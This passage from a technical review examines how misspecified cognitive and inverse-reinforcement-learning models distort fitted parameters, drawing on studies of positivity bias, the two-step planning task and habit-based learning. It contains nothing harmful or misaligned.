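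After a penalty for complexity, a model with habit and a single learning rate fitted at least as well as the hybrid. An analysis that assumed no particular learning rule also found no sign of unequal learning. These results support equal learning rates, although the nonsignificant difference between the rates does not prove that they are equal.

Sugawara and Katahira simulated choices from each participant's estimates under three models, including the one without habit, and recovered the parameters well, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.98. These correlations are probably too high for an experiment of this size, since the simulations had 960 trials per session and the participants had 96. Even perfect recovery would not have shown that the positivity bias came from habit.

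Sugawara and Katahira also reanalyzed two earlier datasets. Palminteri and colleagues had reported both biases in 2017, with 20 people in each condition, but had only considered habit based on the last choice as an explanation. When Sugawara and Katahira fitted the full hybrid model, the positivity bias disappeared (p = 0.88). The confirmation bias shrank but remained significant (p = 0.03). They conclude that habit mainly explains these data, which seems fair, but their analysis does not rule out a weaker confirmation bias.

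The other dataset came from a 2012 study by Niv and colleagues, in which 16 participants chose between certain and risky amounts of money, such as 20 cents for sure or an even chance of 40 cents or nothing. They learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones, and adding habit to the model hardly changed this asymmetry (p = 0.012). The estimated habit was close to zero. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that trials with only one option may have weakened any habit.

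### Simulated people with biases

In IRL, a wrong model of planning can distort the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this with simulated people. They started from the standard equation for the value of a state to a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. They then changed one part at a time to create eight biases.

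| Part changed | Resulting biases |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action (max) | Random errors |
| Beliefs about where actions lead (P) | Overestimating one's control; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward (r) | Loss aversion with reduced sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding up rewards over time | Caring mainly about the best moment |
| Discounting (γ) | Two kinds of shortsightedness; hyperbolic discounting |

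Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. They calculated the exact posterior probability of every reward function and scored the result by

−ln(posterior probability of the true reward)

A lower score is better. If all 64 reward functions are equally likely at first, the score is ln 64 = 4.16 before the researcher sees any behavior. A wrong model can raise the score above this. If it reduces the probability of the true reward to 0.1%, the score is 6.9, and the researcher would have done better to ignore the behavior.

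Chan and colleagues got wrong reward estimates when they treated biased people as softmax choosers with β = 10. In one grid, a shortsighted simulated person takes a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A softmax planner would do this only if the distant reward were not much larger, so the method wrongly infers that it isn't.

Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better results than assuming a softmax chooser. For shortsighted people, even assuming the wrong kind of shortsightedness was better than assuming a softmax chooser. However, each simulated person had only one bias, and real people may have several.

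Biased people can reveal more about their rewards than perfect planners, provided the researcher knows the bias. In the random environments, seven of the eight biases had this effect at some strengths. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically whatever their reward, so their behavior provided only 0.004 of a possible 1.386 units of information about it. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed, and their behavior provided 0.696 units.

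### When a nearly correct model is good enough

Some of these biases were strong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of behavior gives a nearly correct reward. They measure the gap between person and model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average over the person's actions of

ln(actual probability of the action / model's probability of the action)

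If a person picks the better of two options 80% of the time and the model predicts 75%, the gap is 0.007.

Hong and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the reward parameters is at most

(2 / c) × gap

where c is the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood, per choice, over all the parameter values that the researcher considers possible. A small c means that the log-likelihood is nearly flat somewhere. In the 20-choice task, suppose β is fixed at 1 and the researcher estimates the value difference. The curvature is then p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted share of better choices. If the difference can be at most 1.39, c is 0.16, and a gap of 0.007 limits the typical error to 0.30. If the difference can be as large as 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 1.45. The guarantee is therefore weak for parameters that would be hard to recover even with the right model.

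This guarantee does not hold without a minimum curvature. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, any dataset could have come from a person whose behavior is almost exactly what the model predicts but whose reward is very different from the estimate. Their proof alters the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the dataset. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

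Their simulations support this more optimistic view. In three grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping or were too impatient. Reward errors were smaller when the assumed model was closer to the simulated person. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues then inferred the position of the landing pad from the imitator's behavior, using a series of models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitator itself. Models closer to the imitator gave smaller errors.

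This design combines realistic behavior with a reward that is known because the researchers placed the landing pad themselves. But the reward was a single number, so the study provides little evidence about problems where many rewards could explain the same behavior.

### When a slight mistake does great damage

Skalse and Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion in two papers. The earlier one, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), shows which mistakes in a softmax model are harmless with unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward. If the aim is only to learn which policy is best, one version of the model still works for any behavior in which the best action is always the most likely one. The guesser meets this condition, but a shortsighted person may not. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless mistake is a wrong β. A wrong discount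 factor or a wrong belief about where actions lead can be harmful for either aim.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the harm using a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that however small the error in the discount factor or in the model of where actions lead, there are rewards for which the estimate can be off by about 0.5, which is typically the distance between two unrelated rewards.

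The reason is reward shaping, which leaves behavior unchanged at only one discount factor. Suppose two commuters both have β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and walking is worth 2 to each. One is the rider from the earlier example, and the other is a much more extreme trainspotter.

| | Rider | Extreme trainspotter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going to the station | 0 | 297 |
| Reward for the train | 2 | −298 |
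| Reward for the bus | 1 | −299 |
| Total value of going, discount factor 0.99 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Total value of going, no discounting | 2.31 | −0.69 |

The two commuters behave identically, so a researcher who wrongly assumes no discounting will infer the same rewards for both, with going to the station worth 2.29. This is close to the rider's true undiscounted value of 2.31 but badly wrong for the trainspotter, whose true undiscounted rewards favor walking by 2.69.

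The example also shows why the theorem may matter less in practice. For a 1% error in the discount factor to produce a wrong preference, the trainspotter's rewards and penalties have to be about 30 or more, while the rider's rewards are at most 2. For a 0.1% error, the trainspotter's would have to be above 300. This too is a worst case. Skalse and Abate note that excluding some rewards in advance might avoid it, but the researcher would have to be sure that the person's true reward was not among those excluded.

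They also prove that tiny errors in predicted behavior can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. For example, a person with β = 1 who values one option 0.01 more than another picks it 50.25% of the time, while a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two. Requiring larger rewards does not help, because shaping can make the rewards large without making the preference stronger.

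Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits best, which is rarely true in IRL, and for measuring error by the distance between parameters. Multiplying a reward by 10 moves it far by that measure without changing how it ranks policies. The two results are compatible because the optimistic guarantee applies only when the log-likelihood is curved enough. Researchers cannot use either result to estimate how large the error is likely to be in a particular study, but they can estimate it with a mismatched fit, at least for the alternatives they simulate.

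### A mismatch that made little difference

Some wrong models do little harm to the estimates. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (Schumacher, Schnuerch and colleagues, 2024) compares four drift diffusion models whose parameters change during an experiment. The speed of evidence accumulation and the decision boundary drift gradually in the first model, stay constant between sudden jumps in the second, and both drift and jump in the third. In the fourth, they change in random steps that are occasionally very large.

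Schumacher and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 800 trials from each model and trained neural networks to identify which model had produced each dataset. The networks correctly classified data from the model with both drift and jumps only 54% of the time, and classified them as coming from the model with jumps alone 43% of the time. The researchers then fitted each of these two models to data simulated from the other, using 100 datasets. The errors in the estimates were about the same as when they fitted the right model.

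This is reassuring about these two models, but the researchers chose them because they were the easiest to confuse. When the drift is very slow, the combined model is almost the same as the model with jumps alone, and the parameters have the same meaning in both. Fitting the model with drift alone to data with large jumps might well have caused larger errors. The confusion between habit and positivity bias shows that a mismatch can be harmful even when the models produce similar behavior.

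### Reading a confusion matrix

Researchers usually present the results of model recovery in a *confusion matrix*. It has a row for each model that generated data and a column for each candidate model in the comparison.

For example, suppose a researcher wants to know whether people follow the softmax rule or make errors at a constant rate, as the guesser does. Each person makes 20 choices between options that differ in value by 1 and 20 between options that differ by 3. Both models have one parameter, so the researcher can simply pick the one with the higher maximum likelihood. If the simulated softmax choosers have β = 1 and the others pick the better option 80% of the time, the matrix is:

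| Data from | Softmax picked | Constant error rate picked |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88% | 12% |
| Constant error rate | 19% | 81% |

With 100 choices at each difference, both kinds of mistake would fall to about 2%. The matrix also depends on the parameter values used to generate the choices. If β were close to zero, both rules could describe someone who chooses almost at random, and no comparison could reliably distinguish them.

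Each row gives the chance that the comparison picks each model when a particular rule produced the data. A researcher with real data needs the reverse, the chance that a person follows the softmax rule given that the comparison picked that model. If both kinds of people are equally common, that chance is 88/(88 + 19), or 82%. If only one person in ten follows the softmax rule, it is 34%.

Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, used a confusion matrix to interpret conflicting results. They compared models of a task in which people make two choices in a row to win money. One standard penalty for complexity favored a model with several learning mechanisms, and a stricter one favored two simpler versions. In simulations, the comparison often selected a simpler version when the full model had generated the data, so the researchers used the full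 model for their main analysis and repeated the analysis with the simpler versions. The matrix shows that a win for a simpler version is weak evidence against the full model, but it does not show that the full model is right.

In the same study, including response times raised the recovery correlations of several parameters above 0.90 but did little to distinguish the learning mechanisms.

A confusion matrix also can't show that every candidate is wrong. Suppose another person tosses a coin when the options differ by 1, because so little is at stake, but always picks the better option when they differ by 3. In the comparison above, the softmax rule would be selected almost every time. The fitted model would typically predict that this person picks the better option 70% of the time when the difference is 1 and 93% when it is 3, while the true figures are 50% and 100%. The matrix would not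 show this error, because none of its rows come from simulations of such a person.

### Choosing alternatives to simulate

Nobody can simulate every way a model might be wrong, so it makes sense to start from the conclusion and ask what else could produce it. A researcher who wants to report positivity bias should simulate people who learn equally from good and bad outcomes but repeat their choices. To check a claim that a group has unusual rewards, the researcher could simulate people with ordinary rewards who plan less far ahead.

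A researcher can find alternatives they would otherwise overlook by working through the model's equation one part at a time, as Chan and colleagues did. They can also find alternatives in real choices, for example by simulating people with a habit if participants often repeat losing choices, or people who get tired if participants make more errors toward the end.

The strength of each alternative should be realistic. Sugawara and Katahira based the habit in their simulations on estimates from their online participants. Varying the strength upward from zero, where the fitted model matches the simulated one, is also useful because it shows how strong a habit would have to be to produce the reported effect.

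An alternative model can also be too simple. Palminteri and colleagues had considered habit, but not habit that builds up over several choices. Simulating this longer habit would have shown that a model that includes only the last choice could not remove the false bias. Combinations matter too, since a habit and a tendency to favor one side of the screen may have a larger effect together than either has alone.

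The researcher also needs to decide what counts as an error when the two models have different parameters. The guesser has no true β to compare with the fitted value, but the researcher can compare the conclusions that matter, such as which group learns faster or how often a person would take the better option at higher stakes.

If a plausible alternative produces the reported effect, the next step is to fit a model that includes both explanations, as Sugawara and Katahira did with their hybrid. That model needs its own recovery check, because the experiment may have too few trials to separate two explanations that produce similar behavior.

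## Human studies where fitted parameters were misread

Researchers have reinterpreted several parameters after years of use. One is the planning weight in the *two-step task*. Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates* (Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a widely accepted gold standard for separating planning from simpler learning.

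### Measuring planning with two choices

On each trial, the player first picks symbol A or symbol B. A usually leads to state 1 and B to state 2, but on 30% of trials the symbol leads to the other state. In either state, the player makes a second choice and either wins money or gets nothing. The chances of winning drift over time, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose a player picks A, ends up in state 2 through a rare transition, and wins. *Model-free* learning strengthens any choice that leads to a win, so it makes the player more likely to pick A again. Planning, or *model-based* learning, takes into account that B is the usual way to reach state 2, so it makes the player more likely to switch to B. The standard model is a hybrid that gives each symbol the value

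w × planned value + (1 − w) × model-free value

and then applies the softmax rule. A pure planner has w = 1 and a purely model-free learner has w = 0. Many researchers equate model-free learning with habit, so they interpret a low w as a sign of habitual behavior.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) reported a recovery check for a newer version of the task, in which each first choice always leads to the same state. They simulated 200 players and drew each player's w uniformly between 0 and 1. The correlation between true and recovered values was 0.68 for w, 0.82 for the learning rate and only 0.25 for β. Knowing a player's recovered w would reduce the standard deviation of the true w from 0.29 to about 0.21, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. Recovery could be better or worse in the original version.

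Kool and colleagues also gave the original version to about 200 people and simulated both kinds of learner for comparison. They measured how much a win made players repeat their first choice and how much this effect depended on whether the transition was common or rare.

| Players | Effect of a win | Dependence on the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Simulated model-free learners | 0.33 | 0.02 |
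| Simulated planners | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The participants' behavior looked like a mixture of planning and model-free learning. Model comparison was less clear, since the hybrid model scored best under one penalty for complexity and the purely model-free model scored best under a stricter one. But in all the candidate models, anyone who plans is assumed to know how the task works.

### Planners with a mistaken picture of the task

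Feher da Silva and Hare came to question this assumption by accident. According to their essay *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task*, they had designed a two-step task to study habits and found that wins sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, in a way that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task.

In an earlier poster of the same name, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated planners with two kinds of misconception. Some believed that one of the first symbols was unlucky and halved the value of everything it led to. Others learned much more after common transitions (learning rate 0.8) than after rare ones (0.2). Neither kind used model-free learning, but the hybrid model classified both as part planner and part model-free.

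Symbol A leads to state 1 on 70% of trials and symbol B does on 30%, so for a planner who understands the task, A's advantage is 0.4 times the difference in value between the two states. With a learning rate of 0.8, the value of the second choice is 0.8 higher after a win than after a loss. If that choice is the better one in its state, the state's value is also 0.8 higher, which changes the advantage of the symbol chosen first by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The table shows how a win changes the advantage of the symbol the player has just chosen.

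| Planner | After a common transition | After a rare transition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the task | +0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Learns less after rare transitions | +0.32 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| Thinks B is unlucky and picks A 80% of the time | +0.36 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

The hybrid model can explain a positive average only by model-free learning. In this example, a hybrid with a w of about 0.8 would respond to a single trial the same way as either mistaken planner. A recovery check that started from this w would simulate hybrids, so it could not expose the error.

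The simulations showed that the usual interpretation of w could be wrong, but not that it was wrong for real people. To test this, Feher da Silva and Hare kept the original task's probabilities but changed the instructions, telling participants a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained the rare transitions.

| Study | Participants | Median w |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.39 |
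| Kool and colleagues, original version | 206 | 0.27 |
| Magic carpets | 21 | 0.76 |
| Spaceships | 24 | 0.79 |

These comparisons are between separate studies, so the participants may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. Even 0.79 may underestimate how much people planned, because w cannot exceed 1 and any error in a pure planner's estimate therefore makes it too low.

The spaceship task also tested the model-free explanation more directly. Its first screen could show different symbols with the same meaning. Model-free learning should attach a win to the symbols the player saw, so a win should have a weaker effect when the symbols change. The effect was about the same when they changed, which suggests that the remaining effect of wins came from players misunderstanding the task.

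### How much model-free learning is left

*Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2022) is the strongest reply. Peter Dayan worked on both this study and the original 2011 one. The researchers gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified two-step task without explaining how it worked. In the first 300 trials, wins strongly encouraged people to repeat their first choice, and the transition had no clear effect. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 showed significant evidence of planning.

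The researchers then explained the task to 41 of those who were still not planning, and 21 began to plan. Of 16 who got no explanation, only one did. This supports Feher da Silva and Hare's view that instructions matter a great deal. But Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also fitted three models of planners with mistaken beliefs to the choices people made before the explanation, and all three fitted worse than the standard models.

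That result is good evidence that people use model-free learning when they know little about a task. It is weaker evidence about the usual two-step experiment, in which participants receive extensive instructions. The three mistaken planners also represent only a few of the ways to misunderstand a task. However, when other researchers gave the magic-carpet instructions to 59 people, fitting the hybrid model again indicated a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. Excluding participants who had failed questions about the task made little difference.

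Brain imaging has also provided some support for the original interpretation. In a Caltech thesis, Ding found signs of both kinds of learning in many participants. But the analysis used learning models to predict the brain signals, so it is not independent of those models.

Feher da Silva and Hare have softened their claim. The title of their 2019 preprint began *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners*, but they dropped "not model-free learners" from the published title.

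A high w can be misleading too. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare showed that in some versions of the task, purely model-free players produce the dependence on transitions that researchers usually take as evidence of planning. In *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process* (2019), Toyama, Katahira and Ohira fitted several models to the choices of 29 people in Kool and colleagues' newer task. Letting the values of unchosen options fade over time strongly changed the estimated weight on planning, and the choice of model could change which personality traits and symptoms appeared related to the parameters.

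### Learning values or forming habits

The main evidence in the two-step dispute came from changing the instructions. Anne Collins instead used existing data to reinterpret a model of working memory and reward learning that she and Michael Frank had introduced in 2012. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025), she found a pattern in the data that the model could not explain, then built a rival model that could explain it.

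In the task, participants see one picture at a time and learn by trial and error which of three keys is correct for it. A block contains between two and six pictures. People learn small sets almost immediately and large sets gradually. The original model explains this by combining a fast working memory, which forgets quickly and has limited capacity, with slow learning of values. Apart from occasional random presses, the probability of pressing a key is

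m × (probability from working memory) + (1 − m) × (probability from slow learning)

where m = ρ × min(1, K/n). Here n is the number of pictures, K is the capacity of working memory, and ρ is the person's overall reliance on it. If K = 3 and ρ = 0.9, working memory has a weight of 0.9 in blocks of three pictures but only 0.45 in blocks of six.

Slow learning updates the value of the pressed key as in the slot-machine model, counting a correct key as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The learning rate α, which can be smaller for wrong keys, is supposed to measure how quickly people learn values from feedback.

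Collins tested this interpretation by examining mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys, so a person who learns from failure should avoid the one they have already tried more often. Participants did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included six-picture blocks. In two datasets, when participants made mistakes late in large sets, they even tended to choose the wrong key they had pressed more often.

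The original model could not reproduce this pattern. Even a version in which slow learning ignored failures predicted that people would keep avoiding past mistakes, because working memory still influences choices in large sets. Collins found that the best model treated a wrong press as correct, so every press strengthened the association between the picture and the key.

Suppose the slow component gives both wrong keys a value of 1/3, and the person presses one of them. With α = 0.1, the original rule lowers that key's value to 0.30, while Collins's rule raises it to 0.40. Collins fixed β at 25, so the slow component would make that key 0.43 times as likely to be pressed as the other wrong key under the original rule, and 5.3 times as likely under Collins's rule. With this rule, the slow component learns only which keys the person has pressed for each picture, not their values, so α measures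 how quickly a habit forms. This is a stricter sense of habit than in the two-step task, where model-free learning still depends on wins.

Collins analyzed seven datasets with a total of 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia. The habit model fitted best in all six datasets with truthful feedback. A similar model fitted best in the seventh, in which 34 people sometimes received misleading feedback.

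Habit alone cannot learn which option is better, and it performed at chance in simulations of a slot-machine task. But when Collins added a simple memory of the last outcome, the habit component came to favor the better machine much as a value learner would, because memory guided choices toward that machine and habit then repeated them. The evidence Collins used requires more than one possible mistake, so most slot-machine tasks, which have only two options, cannot provide it.

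Collins checked both parameter and model recovery. In the main text, Collins calls the rate of random presses "highly recoverable" but gives no correlations for the other parameters. Even perfect recovery of α in the original model would not have revealed the problem.

People may still learn values, but not need to when feedback is always truthful. Collins thinks this explanation is unlikely, partly because the habit model also did better with misleading feedback. A model that combines working memory, habit and value learning can also reproduce the pattern of mistakes. It fitted worse than the model without value learning, but Collins accepts that value learning could play a larger role in other experiments.

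Some versions of the task end with a test without feedback, given too late for working memory to help. Collins acknowledges that the results agree with standard accounts of value learning. *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems*, a study of anxiety, found that models in which working memory and value learning operate independently could not explain choices in the test, and rejected them for that reason. A habit model would also have to explain those choices.

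### Noisy choices or a wrong model

Unlike Collins, a researcher who suspects that a model is wrong may have no specific alternative in mind. One option is to compare the model with a flexible predictor, such as a neural network, that makes few assumptions about how people choose. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024) used this approach in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* to ask why the hybrid model of the two-step task predicts some people worse than others. The poorly predicted people may make noisier choices, or the model may be wrong for them, and either could produce a low β.

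A *recurrent neural network* processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in its internal state. Ger and colleagues' network had 192 parameters and predicted each first choice from earlier choices, transitions and wins. If the network predicts new choices much better than the hybrid model does, the choices contain a pattern the hybrid model missed. If both predict equally badly, noise is the more likely explanation for the poor predictions.

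The researchers simulated 100 hybrid players, 100 who only repeated past choices, and 100 who chose at random with a bias toward one option that could change from trial to trial. They then imagined a laboratory that knew only one of these models and used the network to identify players who did not follow it. The network was right about 86% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler statistical predictor and 67% for labeling every player a mismatch. The researchers had already trained the network on other players simulated from the same three models, an advantage it would not have with real people.

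Ger and colleagues then analyzed data from 54 people aged 14 to 24 who had each completed the task three times over about 18 months. The hybrid model predicted choices less well for people with lower IQ scores (correlation 0.28). If the model was wrong for these people in particular, the network should have improved predictions more for them than for others. They found no clear evidence of this and provisionally concluded that people with lower scores made noisier choices.

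A second measure supported the same conclusion. The researchers trained a separate network for each person and recorded when further training stopped improving its predictions of new choices. In simulations, improvement stopped earlier for noisier players. It also stopped earlier for people with lower IQ scores, after an average of 227 rounds of training for the lower-scoring half of the group and 333 for the higher-scoring half.

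The evidence does not rule out model error as part of the explanation. Ger and colleagues estimated an 81% probability that the network's advantage was larger for people with lower scores, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. On average, the network's log-likelihood was about 19 higher per session than the hybrid model's. The uncertainty interval includes an advantage up to about 14 larger for a person whose IQ is 20 points lower. The sessions were also months apart, so a person who changed strategy between them could look noisy.

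The network predicted choices better than the hybrid model at all levels of IQ, which suggests that the hybrid model misses something in most people. But some of the network's advantage may come from what it learned about typical behavior, because Ger and colleagues first trained it on data from 515 other people, while they fitted the hybrid model to each person separately. Fitting the hybrid model with a group-level prior would make the comparison fairer.

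Even a fair comparison would not show what the model had missed. To investigate this, Eckstein, Summerfield, Daw and colleagues (2026) put neural networks inside cognitive models and tested which parts had to be more flexible. In a large dataset of human reward learning, successful models needed several independent memory variables that could keep a detailed record of past events. The researchers conclude that this calls into question all models that learn by gradually updating a single predicted reward for each option. If they are right, the learning rate in the slot-machine model may also need a new interpretation, even if researchers can recover it accurately.
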